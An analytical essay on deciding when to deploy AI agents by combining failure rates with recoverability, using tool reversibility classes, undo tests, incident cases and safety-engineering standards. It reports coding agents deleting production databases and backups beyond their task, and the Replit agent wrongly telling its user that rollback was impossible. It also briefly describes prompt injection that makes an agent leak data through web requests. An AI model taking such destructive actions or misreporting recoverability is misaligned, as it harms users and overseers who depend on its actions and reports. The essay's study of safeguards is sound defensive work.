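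Waghmare and Sufi use these requirements to define five "reversibility classes". They assign a class to each of 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to other software.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing | Act alone | 333 |
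| R1, restorable | Writing back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A known action that leads to an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or act within an approved budget | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, as with disclosure or permanent destruction | Never act alone | 115 |

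Of the 203 tools that change something, 115 are in R4 and only 31 in R1. Each tool's starting class reflects the worst it can do, and additional rules can lower the class for harmless uses, so these counts don't mean that most of what agents do is irreversible. The labels are also drafts prepared with AI assistance.

To check the labels, Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the original label, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. In the two extreme classes, R0 and R4, 58 of 68 tools kept their class, but only 17 of the other 80 did. Only one of the 31 tools labelled as exactly restorable stayed in that class.

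The review shows how much the answer depends on assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change. It doesn't show which labels are right, because a coauthor who sees an AI's suggestions isn't an independent judge. A company that believes it can restore something exactly should test this before relying on it.

Toolmakers' labels are no substitute for the registry. The protocol lets toolmakers mark a tool as read-only or destructive, but it has no label for actions that a company can compensate for. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the labels into their own classes, the results differed from the registry for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare.

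### How an undo can destroy later work

Restoring a snapshot from before the agent acted undoes the agent's changes, but it also erases everything anyone has done since. If the retailer's agent sets 300 wrong prices at nine in the morning, restoring last night's database at noon corrects the prices but loses the morning's orders.

Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. After an agent edited a file, a colleague edited a separate paragraph, and the researchers then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring the snapshot erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A three-way merge, which compares the original file, the agent's version and the current one, removed only the agent's edit. When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

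The same problem appeared in Git, a version-control system. Its usual command for undoing the latest recorded change, or commit, worked in the ordinary case. But if a colleague had made a commit after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. In a database test, the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the row, yet the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted.

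A company that checks a repair by comparing the result with the original state would approve one that erased later work. It needs to check both that the mistake is gone and that the later work is still there.

The tests also showed why a company should save the earlier state before the agent acts. One database tool made its changes permanent before reporting back, so a later rollback command had nothing to reverse. The researchers could undo the change only when they had saved the old values beforehand.

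The same action can be recoverable in one setting and not in another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a more elaborate editor was lost in all three. The tests used small artificial files and databases chosen to check particular claims, so they can't measure how often an undo fails in practice. The results still show that a company has to test recovery in its own systems.

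### Disclosure

If the retailer's agent emails one customer's address to another, deleting the message may remove it from the company's records, but the recipient has already read it, and no backup can make them forget it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify any intended delivery of content to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message.

Zhai and colleagues classify sent emails as compensable because the sender can follow up with a correction. Which view is right depends on the harm. A correction repairs the harm from a wrong delivery date if the customer reads it before taking a day off work, but it can't undo the leak of an address. The strict rule would also be impractical in customer service. Every reply sends content to an outsider, so the agent could never answer alone. The retailer can instead assess, for each kind of message, whether a prompt correction would repair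 the harm. Waghmare and Sufi caution that their classes don't replace an assessment of severity.

An agent can also disclose information while appearing only to read. When it opens a web page, it sends a request to whoever runs the site, and that request can contain customer data. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in material the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection.

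Waghmare and Sufi examined this risk by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see where different rules would have stopped to require a person's approval. Attackers' instructions succeeded in 47 of the runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the attack to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before every change would have stopped 18 of the 29 actions. Their guard, which also requires approval when an agent that has read data tries to contact an unapproved destination, would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 runs without an attack, the guard would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for the simpler rule.

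All 11 additional catches came from treating web reads as possible leaks. When the researchers treated them as ordinary reads, the guard caught only 18. The result therefore supports controlling web access but provides little evidence about whether the five classes are useful. Asking for approval also doesn't stop an action that the person approves, and both rules would ask often. The guard would have interrupted all but 119 of the 770 attack-free runs in which the agent had completed its task. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, are stricter and block actions whose reversibility score is too low.

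### What companies recovered after three data losses

In July 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted the production database of the software investor Jason Lemkin. Lemkin wrote at the time that the agent had told him a rollback was impossible, but that it worked when he tried it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could restore. So an agent's own statement about whether a mistake is reversible is weak evidence for r.

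Recovery on Replit also depends on a customer's access and plan. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, people with read-only access can't restore a database, and only some plans include scheduled backups. An employee who notices a deletion may not have permission to reverse it.

Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database and all the backups of its storage volume. PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent was working on a test version of the system but used an access token with broad permissions. A single token could therefore be used to delete both the data and the backups needed to restore it.

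The cloud provider, Railway, initially indicated that it could not recover the data or the backups. It later restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also broadened its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours, so more customers have time to undo them.

PocketOS could not have counted on that rescue. The forum user docrocket-mad wrote in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that Railway had used off-site disaster backups it keeps for its own purposes. When docrocket-mad asked for help with an accidental deletion, someone replied that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had set up backups. Under Waghmare and Sufi's definitions, a recovery that needs the provider's help belongs in R3, even if it restores every record. When the retailer estimates r,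 it should count only backups it has the right to use and its agent can't delete.

The Swedish broadcaster TV4 lost the edited second season of a reality show, *The Challenge Sverige*, in October 2026. Early reports blamed an AI agent, and *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed a claim by a newspaper's sources that the production company had let one into its server. According to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026), TV4's investigation found that human error was responsible and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed.

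The case is still useful for measuring recoverability, because a failed backup is equally useless whether a person or an agent deleted the original. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again. But the first reports estimated that many hundreds of days of work were lost, and TV4 had to move the premiere from November 22 to 2027. TV4 can recover if the harm is having no show at all, but not if the harm is missing the November broadcast, because the season couldn't be re-edited in time. The retailer also has to define the harm before it can say whether a repair came in time.

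In all three cases, people noticed the loss soon enough to act, since a missing database or television season is hard to overlook. The cases therefore provide evidence about the later steps of recovery, but not about errors that nobody notices. They also can't show how often companies recover, because a deletion reversed in ten minutes rarely makes the news.

### How many failures a team can repair

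Even if staff can repair any single failure, they may not be able to repair all of them. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and fails at 1% of them, or 100 a day. If the company notices every failure but its team can repair only 80 a day, the backlog grows by 20 each day. After 20 days it reaches 400, or five days' work. If failures can be undone only within five days, new ones will then start to become permanent before anyone reaches them.

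A two-week trial would not reveal this, because the team would still repair every failure in time. The retailer should record the size of the backlog during a trial as well as the share of failures repaired. If the backlog grows steadily, r will eventually fall even though the agent and the staff have not changed.

After day 20, r depends on the order in which staff handle cases. If they always take the oldest case first, every case they reach will have expired, and r will drop to zero even though they still complete 80 repairs a day. If they skip expired cases, they can repair 80 of each day's 100 failures in time, so r will settle at 80%.

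To avoid a permanent backlog, the company could limit the agent to 8,000 tasks a day, which would produce about 80 failures. The actual limit would need to be somewhat lower, because some days will bring more failures than average and some employees will be ill. Staff may also get slower at repairs if they no longer practise the work themselves.

Better detection can overload a team that seems to be coping. If the company notices only 70 of the 100 daily failures, its staff can repair all 70, and r is 70%. If a new monitoring system raises the number noticed to 90, the backlog grows by 10 a day and reaches five days' work after 40 days. The monitoring is still worthwhile, because r settles at 80% if staff skip expired cases, but the company needs more staff to reach 90%. False alarms would also use up staff time.

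Averages also hide sudden surges, such as the wrong closures a bad update can cause overnight. A tool that reopens every account the agent closed that night would be much faster than staff working through them one by one, but it would also reopen accounts closed for good reason, such as fraud. The retailer should build such a tool before it needs one and test whether it can separate mistaken closures from justified ones.

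### For whom a failure is recoverable

A company can often undo a failure's effects on itself without undoing the effects on its customer. If the retailer wrongly refuses a $400 refund and pays it a month later, its accounts are correct again, but the customer may have missed a rent payment and paid a late fee in the meantime. The retailer can cover the fee if it knows about it, but it can't undo the weeks of worry.

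The systems described above mostly measure recovery from the operator's point of view. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable if the remaining difference is acceptable to the principal, the party on whose authority the agent acts. Zhai and colleagues check whether the outcome meets the user's new instructions, and the severity score in STRATUS measures the health of the cloud service. None of these tests measures whether the outcome is acceptable to other people affected by the action. For example, Railway restored PocketOS's data, but PocketOS's car-rental customers had already suffered the disruption.

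The retailer should therefore estimate r separately for the people its agent can harm. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 100 refunds and the retailer pays them all within two weeks. If 30 of those customers needed the money within a week and were paid later than that, r is 100% for the retailer but only 70% for the customers. To raise r for the customers, the retailer has to find out when they need their money and pay the most urgent refunds first.

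## Weighing reliability against recoverability

Once the retailer has estimated p and r for a region, it can calculate what the agent's mistakes will cost there and compare that with what the agent saves. Suppose the agent reviews accounts that look fraudulent and decides which to close. If it closes an honest trader's account, staff may reopen it in time at little cost, but if they are too late, the trader may have lost a season's sales.

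### The expected-loss rule

Let c₁ be the cost of a failure that someone repairs in time, and c₂ the cost of one that nobody repairs in time. A task fails with probability p. Once it has failed, it costs c₁ with probability r and c₂ with probability 1 − r, so the expected loss per task is

p[r·c₁ + (1 − r)·c₂].

The retailer should deploy the agent only if this loss is smaller than b, the agent's benefit per task over the current arrangement. The benefit includes saved labour and the cost of mistakes that staff make now, minus the cost of running and monitoring the agent. c₁ and c₂ should include harm to customers, or the retailer will deploy the agent too widely.

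Suppose b is $5, a repaired closure costs $20 in staff time and apologies, and an unrepaired one costs the trader $20,000.

| Failure rate (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Expected loss per task | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | $10.19 | No |
| 0.5% | 95% | $5.10 | No |
| 1% | 99% | $2.20 | Yes |

In the first row, the loss is 0.01 × (0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 20,000), or 0.01 × (19 + 1,000). Almost all of it comes from the 5% of failures that staff don't repair in time. Halving the failure rate leaves the loss just above the benefit, while raising r to 99% brings it well below.

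This comparison overstates the effect of recoverability. Raising r from 95% to 99% cuts unrecovered failures to a fifth, but halving p cuts them only to a half. If the retailer instead cut p to a fifth, the loss would be $2.04, slightly less than with the higher r. As long as unrecovered failures account for most of the loss, cutting p or 1 − r by the same proportion saves about the same amount, so the retailer should make whichever cut is cheaper. If it buys its model from a vendor, the cheaper cut will often be in 1 − r, because it can add a nightly check or keep account data for longer without waiting for a better model.

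The rule also gives the highest failure rate the retailer can accept at each level of recoverability.

| Recovery rate (r) | Highest acceptable failure rate (p) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025% |
| 90% | 0.25% |
| 95% | 0.49% |
| 99% | 2.3% |
| 99.9% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 25% |

An agent that is wrong one time in ten would be worth deploying if staff repaired 99.9% of its mistakes. If they could repair none, it would have to be wrong less than once in 4,000 tasks. At a 99.9% repair rate, routine repairs account for half the loss. Repairing a larger share of mistakes can't reduce that half, so the agent has to make fewer mistakes to reduce it.

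These calculations treat p and r as known, but the retailer only has estimates. Running 300 tests and 60 drills without a failure supports a p of at most 1% and an r of at least 95%, but the expected loss could still be as high as $10.19. That is too high to justify deployment, so the retailer needs more drills, more tests or a smaller c₂.

### When a low average is not enough

Now suppose the agent improves until p is 0.1% and r is 99%, and a larger company gives it a million tasks a year. The expected loss is only 22 cents per task, far below the $5 benefit. But the agent will fail about 1,000 times a year, and about ten of those failures will be permanent. The company may be able to compensate ten traders who lose $20,000 each, but few people would accept the same calculation if each permanent failure were a death.

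When we rely on an average, we also assume that the company will survive to collect the later benefits. Suppose one kind of failure would leak every customer's data and permanently close the business, at a loss of $20 million. If its probability is one in ten million per task, it adds only $2 to the expected loss per task. But at a million tasks a year, the company has a 9.5% chance of closing in any given year and a 63% chance of closing within ten years.

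An average also doesn't show who gains and who loses. A company may save $5 on each of a million tasks while ten people bear nearly all the harm. The company can compensate some of them, but not any who die.

The company therefore needs a second condition, a limit on unrecovered failures. If the system performs N tasks a year and the company will accept an average of at most K unrecovered failures a year, then N·p(1 − r) must be no greater than K. Unlike the expected loss per task, N·p(1 − r) grows with the number of tasks. If a company at its limit doubles the number of tasks, it has to halve p(1 − r).

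To reduce unrecovered failures from ten a year to one, the company could raise r from 99% to 99.9% or cut p from 0.1% to 0.01%. Even then, an average of one a year means a 63% chance of at least one in any year. For a 95% chance of having none in a year, the average has to be about 0.05, or one every twenty years.

Measuring the two quantities separately makes such a limit easier to test. By the rule of three, the company would need 3 million tasks without an unrecovered failure to show directly that they happen less than once in a million tasks. It could instead run 6,000 trials, with 3,000 failure-free tasks supporting a p below 0.1% and 3,000 successful drills supporting an r above 99.9%. However, the confidence that both bounds hold is only about 90%. Multiplying the two results will also badly understate the risk if the drills don't resemble the agent's real failures.

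### How engineering standards set the limit

Safety engineers have long separated the chance that something goes wrong from the chance that a safeguard fails to stop it. The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when sensors detect dangerous pressure. Rausand explains in *Reliability of Safety Systems* that engineers compare the risk from the equipment with the risk they consider tolerable. The gap between the two determines how much the safeguards must reduce the risk, which the standard expresses as one of four safety integrity levels.

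| Safety integrity level | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often or continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

Suppose a reactor overheats once every five years, and its owner will tolerate an explosion once in 10,000 years. The shutdown system may then fail on at most one overheating in 2,000, or 0.05%, which requires level 3. The overheating corresponds to an agent's failure, and the shutdown system to the checks that catch it. If the owner made the reactor overheat less often, a less reliable shutdown system would be enough.

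Engineers can count several layers of protection toward the risk reduction only if the layers are independent, which for Rausand requires that no common cause can disable two of them together. A second AI that checks the first would often fail this test, since Pan and colleagues report strong joint failures among agents built on the same model.

However, a company can't simply assign its agent an integrity level. The software company itemis points out that the numbers in the standard apply to random hardware failures, not to faults in specifications or software. Most of an AI's mistakes are of the second kind, for which the standard sets requirements on how engineers develop the system. The retailer can still measure how often these mistakes occur, as long as it tests again when the agent or the traffic changes.

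The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, takes human intervention into account explicitly. Becker, Yount and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, applied it to a system that keeps a car in its lane. Analysts rate each hazard on three scales:

- Severity runs from S1 for light or moderate injuries to S3 for life-threatening or fatal ones.
- Exposure runs from E1 to E4, according to how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous.
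- Controllability runs from C1, where people can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where they can hardly avoid it or can't at all.

Each scale also has a zero class for negligible cases. The standard uses a table to convert the three ratings into a required integrity level, from A to D, the strictest. This is equivalent to adding the class numbers, where a total of 10 requires level D, 9 requires C, 8 requires B and 7 requires A. Lower totals require only ordinary quality management. A hazard that is one class harder to control therefore raises the requirement as much as one that is one class more severe, and a potentially fatal hazard can get a low level if it is rare or easy to control.

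Becker and colleagues found that a fault that lets the car drift out of its lane needs level B if the driver is paying attention and level D if not. The fault and the crash are the same in both cases, but an inattentive driver isn't ready to correct the steering. The team cites studies in which inattentive drivers took between 0.7 and about 10 seconds to respond or look back at the road. At 100 km/h, a car covers nearly 280 metres in 10 seconds. For highly automated cars, the team assumed the worst controllability throughout, because some designs have no steering wheel.

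Controllability isn't quite the same as recoverability, because the driver has to act before the crash, while the retailer can reopen an account after closing it. But the lane-keeping result also applies to the retailer's clerks, because a calculation that assumes they pay attention no longer holds once they approve everything by reflex.

The best-known limit of this kind is in aviation, where a catastrophic failure may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this limit from an overall target of fewer than one accident in 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each may happen at no more than a hundredth of that rate.

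The retailer can divide its own limit in the same way. If it accepts one unrecovered failure a year across 20 regions, it could allow each region one every 20 years, or give a larger share of the total to the regions where the agent is most useful.

Nobody can test an aircraft for the three billion hours that the rule of three would require, so engineers have to argue largely from its design. Under *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, designers must assume that further failures will follow the first during the same flight, unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. The guidance adds that a single protective technique, such as a backup system, is seldom enough.

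### Problems with risk matrices

Many organisations avoid such calculations by using a risk matrix, a table that combines a rating for frequency with a rating for severity to give a colour or a priority. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, often less than 10%. They can give the same rating to very different risks, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on a matrix can be worse than random.

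A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each scale at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. Two low ratings make a low risk, and one high rating makes a medium risk. A hazard with severity 0.6 and frequency 0.15 is rated medium, although the product of the two is only 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 and frequency 0.35 is rated low, but its product is 0.14. Under these assumptions, every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one.

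Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, looked for this problem in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can transmit. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated, as Cox's argument requires. The matrix nevertheless put the larger risks in the higher category, though risks within its low category differed by up to a thousandfold. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added artificial data points from a curve they had fitted. They concluded that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

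The same problem affects a matrix of reliability and recoverability. Suppose the retailer rates a region green if p is below 1% and r is above 90%, and amber if it meets only one of these conditions. A region with a p of 0.9% and an r of 91% is rated green, even though it has about 81 unrecovered failures per 100,000 tasks, while a region with a p of 2% and an r of 99.9% has about 2 and is rated amber. The ISO 26262 table is also a matrix, with a third scale added, so it can't distinguish between hazards within a class either.

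When the retailer has no measurements, a matrix may still help it decide which regions to examine first. Once the retailer has estimates of p and r, it should multiply them.

### Guidance on reversible and irreversible actions

Guidance on AI agents has begun to include reversibility, but without numerical limits. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* (2025) names three factors that determine how much monitoring an agent needs: the stakes of its actions, their reversibility, and its affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs more monitoring than one that follows a fixed workflow.

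The guidance lists financial transactions, deleted data and sent messages as irreversible. This is too coarse for the retailer, because it puts an underpaid refund in the same category as a legal demand. But Partnership on AI recognises an intermediate case, where an agent acts through another company's software and that company may or may not allow a reversal.

It also recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. The retailer can check reversible actions at whatever point catches the most errors, but it has to check an irreversible action before the agent takes it. Partnership on AI warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, so the retailer has to subtract the monitoring cost from b.

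Pan and colleagues include reversibility among the requirements for an agent's conduct, alongside authorisation, honesty and privacy. They suggest giving each agent a written operating procedure, much like a junior employee's, that lists the actions a person must confirm. Engineers should then enforce the list through permissions that the agent can't waive. The retailer could use this method to impose a limit, but it would still have to decide which actions to list and how many permanent failures to accept.

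Rabanser and colleagues come closest to setting two separate conditions. Their safety score resembles an expected loss, but they also treat any decline in it as a hard constraint.

### Waiting as an option

If an agent fails either condition, the retailer can wait for a better model or run a pilot rather than reject the agent for good. Even if the agent meets both conditions, waiting may be worth more than deploying now.

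*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models this choice for a company deciding whether to pay for a full deployment. The irreversible part is the money spent on integration and retraining, not harm to customers. Suppose full deployment costs $100,000. The current model would earn $50,000 a year, and next year's would earn either $60,000 or $180,000, with equal probability. If the company deploys now, its software captures only 30% of any improvement. If it waits, it can see next year's model before deciding whether to pay. A pilot works like waiting, but also teaches the company enough to earn 10% more from whatever model it later deploys.

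| What next year's model will earn | Deploy now | Wait | Pilot, before its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 or $180,000 | $21,000 | $40,000 | $49,000 |
| $20,000 or $220,000 | $21,000 | $60,000 | $71,000 |
| $80,000 or $200,000 | $27,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |

The figures are invented, but they reproduce Tewari's main results. The second row has the same average as the first but more uncertainty, which makes waiting more valuable because the company can decline a poor model and still benefit from a good one. In the third row, next year's model is $20,000 better in either case. This raises the value of deploying now by $6,000 and the value of waiting by $10,000, so faster progress can be a reason to wait. A pilot beats waiting only if it costs less than the learning is worth ($9,000 in the first row).

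If the software could capture 80% of later improvements instead of 30%, deploying now would be worth $56,000 in the table's first row and would beat both alternatives. A company can therefore reduce the value of waiting by making its AI model easy to replace. Tewari, who works at an investment firm, bases this analysis on a theoretical model that uses no data on real companies and assumes there is no competition. A retailer whose rivals are already cutting prices with AI may lose more by waiting than the table shows.

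### Waiting to learn about permanent harm

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) makes the leading argument for gradual adoption when a technology could permanently harm society. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be dangerous. If it is dangerous, a disaster eventually reveals this, and each sector using the technology has some chance of being unable to switch back. Sectors that can't switch back suffer the damage indefinitely.

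Society learns simply by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that the technology is dangerous, however many sectors use it. A sector should adopt the technology when the gain from using it now exceeds

(chance that the disaster arrives now) × (chance that the sector can't switch back) × (future losses if it can't).

This has the same structure as the expected-loss rule. The first factor corresponds to p, the second to 1 − r and the third to c₂. There is no c₁, because a sector that can switch back does so without loss.

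The sectors with the least potential damage should adopt first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the pace with a 20% initial chance that the technology is dangerous and a 50% chance that a sector can't switch back. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. After 40 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous is still about 3%.

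Faster improvement in the technology slows adoption for two reasons. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes the distant future more valuable, so a few years' delay matters less. But when the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order, starting where the harm falls mainly on others. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government can improve on this by graduating deployment across the economy, letting low-damage sectors choose freely while barring the rest until a set date. The same reasoning applies inside a company, where the department that saves money by using an agent may not be the one that handles the complaints.

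Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, challenges the assumption that time alone reveals harm. If some harms appear only when people use the technology, society can't learn about them by waiting. In Gans's model, society chooses how widely to use AI in a first period and then chooses again. Wider use makes society more likely to discover any harm that exists.

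Suppose the benefit of AI is 1 in each period, the damage is 4 if it is harmful, and both periods count equally. If society learns nothing from using AI, it should use it only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If using it everywhere would reveal whether it is harmful, and society could then stop, the limit rises to 40%. At a 30% chance of harm, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. The second brings an expected gain of 0.7, because there is a 70% chance that AI proves harmless and society keeps using it. The overall expected gain is 0.5.

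The next table gives the best share of AI use in the first period for two starting beliefs. Laboratory tests, where available, have a 50% chance of finding a harm that exists.

| Can society reverse its use of AI? | Chance of harm | If only use reveals harm | If laboratory tests reveal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | 28% | 100% | 0% |
| No | 20% | 67% | 0% |
| No | 28% | 43% | 0% |

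These shares follow from the payoffs in Gans's 2024 draft. Some of the draft's formulas don't match those payoffs, apparently because of algebra errors, but the pattern matches the one Gans describes. The two sides differ in their assumptions about how harm comes to light, whether society can reverse adoption, and how likely harm seemed at the start. When society can't reverse adoption, learning by use makes an optimist more cautious, but it can persuade a moderate pessimist to try the technology in part of the economy.

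Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Gans less than it appears. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Neither position supports using AI everywhere at once when the harm would be permanent.

The retailer can choose how to learn about the agent task by task. It can test the agent's legal notices in shadow mode, so it has no reason to let the agent send any just to learn. How customers react when the agent refuses refunds is harder to learn without a live trial. Those refusals are also easier to reverse than legal notices, so a small live trial makes sense. Gans's model overstates the case for a large trial in one company, because a few thousand varied cases reveal most common errors whether the company handles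 10,000 cases a year or 10 million.

Some harms emerge only with both time and scale. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both when a company can't reverse an expansion and is more eager to expand than society would like. The paper proves that a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how far the technology may expand in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company may expand more slowly than the cap allows if it has private reasons for caution. Among the policies that achieve this worst-case result, the cap is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later without having committed to it in advance.

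The proof assumes that the regulator can work out the best path from the public evidence, which is the hard part in practice. But a company can use the same arrangement internally, with a safety team setting the maximum pace and managers free to go slower. The model also explains why two weeks at full volume cannot replace six months at low volume, since some customers take months to notice a closed account.

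### People also fail

Refusing to deploy an agent leaves the work to people, who may also cause permanent harm. Clerks close the wrong accounts, and radiologists miss tumours. Customers can suffer too while they wait three weeks for an overworked clerk. Anyone who counts only the AI's failures will reject some systems that would have reduced the total harm.

The expected-loss rule already allows for this, because b includes the cost of staff's current mistakes. Suppose clerks wrongly decide 2% of the suspected-fraud cases, but staff repair 98% of those mistakes in time. With the same costs as before, their expected loss is $8.39 per case. An agent with a p of 1% and an r of 95% makes half as many mistakes but loses $10.19 per case, because its mistakes are harder to catch. If it also saves $3 per case in labour, its total benefit is $11.39, which exceeds its expected loss by $1.20, so the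 rule favours deployment.

Permanent failures would still rise from 40 to 50 per 100,000 cases, so the retailer would save money while ten more traders lost their business. To avoid this, it can require the agent to meet the expected-loss rule and also to cause no more permanent failures than the clerks do. Here, raising r to 96% would be enough.

A fixed limit can also do harm by keeping out an AI that makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose radiologists at a hospital miss 40 treatable tumours a year, an AI would miss 25, and the hospital's limit is 10. If the hospital applies the limit only to the AI, it will reject the AI and miss 15 more tumours a year. Where people already cause permanent harm, the limit should start at the number of cases they cause now and fall from there. A fixed limit makes more sense for harm that the AI would introduce, such as legal demands that the retailer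 doesn't currently send.

Acemoglu and Lensman's argument is also weaker where the old way of working does permanent damage. In their model, the old technology causes none, so the only harm from delay is lost output, which later growth can make up for. But if patients die while a hospital waits for more evidence about a system that would have saved them, no later growth can reverse those deaths.

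But the comparison with people has to be fair. If the retailer audits every decision by the agent but counts only the clerks' mistakes that customers report, the clerks will look better than they are. If it gives the clerks the difficult cases and the agent the easy ones, the clerks will look worse than they are. The retailer should have the same reviewers grade both on the same cases, without knowing who made each decision.

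Clerks and an agent with the same failure rate can pose different risks. Fifty clerks make most of their mistakes separately, while a fault in one agent can cause more wrong closures in a night than staff can repair in time. The retailer should compare each arrangement's plausible worst day as well as its average day.

Besides keeping the present arrangement, the retailer could have the agent recommend closures while clerks make the decisions, or it could give the clerks the nightly check it had planned for the agent. If that check alone would halve the clerks' unrecovered failures, the retailer should credit the improvement to the check and compare the agent with clerks who have it too.

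## When recoverability is the binding constraint

The retailer can reduce permanent failures by making its agent fail less often or by repairing more of its failures. In some regions, only one of these will change the decision. Recoverability is the binding constraint when no achievable level of reliability would make a deployment acceptable, but a better way to catch or repair failures would.

Suppose the retailer sends 480 legal demands a year and will accept one wrong demand every 20 years, or 0.05 a year. Today's agent gets 0.5% of them wrong, and nobody can take a demand back once it is sent. The retailer could buy the best agent available, or keep today's agent and hold each demand for three days while a clerk phones the customer and checks the account.

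| Arrangement | Failure rate (p) | Recovery rate (r) | Wrong demands sent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agent | 0.5% | 0% | 2.4 |
| Best agent available | 0.1% | 0% | 0.48 |
| Today's agent with a three-day hold | 0.5% | 98% | 0.048 |

The best agent would still exceed the limit almost tenfold, while the hold brings even today's agent just under it.

A future agent might be reliable enough to do without the hold, but it would have to be wrong less than once in 9,600 demands. By the rule of three, the retailer would need 28,800 demands without an error to show that. This would take 60 years at its present volume, so the retailer could not practically establish that an agent was reliable enough.

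Reliability is the binding constraint when failures are easy to undo but too common. Suppose an AI agent writes small changes to a program under version control, so an engineer can discard any of them with one command. Writing a change herself takes her 20 minutes, and checking one of the agent's takes 8 minutes. If the agent gets 70% of its changes wrong, she spends 8 minutes checking each change and another 20 rewriting seven out of ten, for an average of 22 minutes, which is slower than working without the agent. If it got only half of its changes wrong, the average would fall to 18 minutes. Quicker checking would also help, but a better undo command would make no difference.

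### The use of force

When a weapon strikes the wrong target, nobody can repair the harm to the people it kills. They may be civilians or the attacker's own soldiers, and they rarely had any say in the weapon's use.

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, does not specify a tolerable failure rate. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says a weapon must have demonstrated appropriate performance and reliability under realistic conditions. Its design must also let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

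Any limit on the failure rate would be hard to meet. In a campaign of 10,000 strikes, a weapon that chose the wrong target 1% of the time would hit 100 wrong targets. Reducing that to an average of one would require a failure rate of 0.01%, and the military would need 30,000 realistic trials without an error to support that rate. The enemy would also start using decoys and disguises that the trials didn't include.

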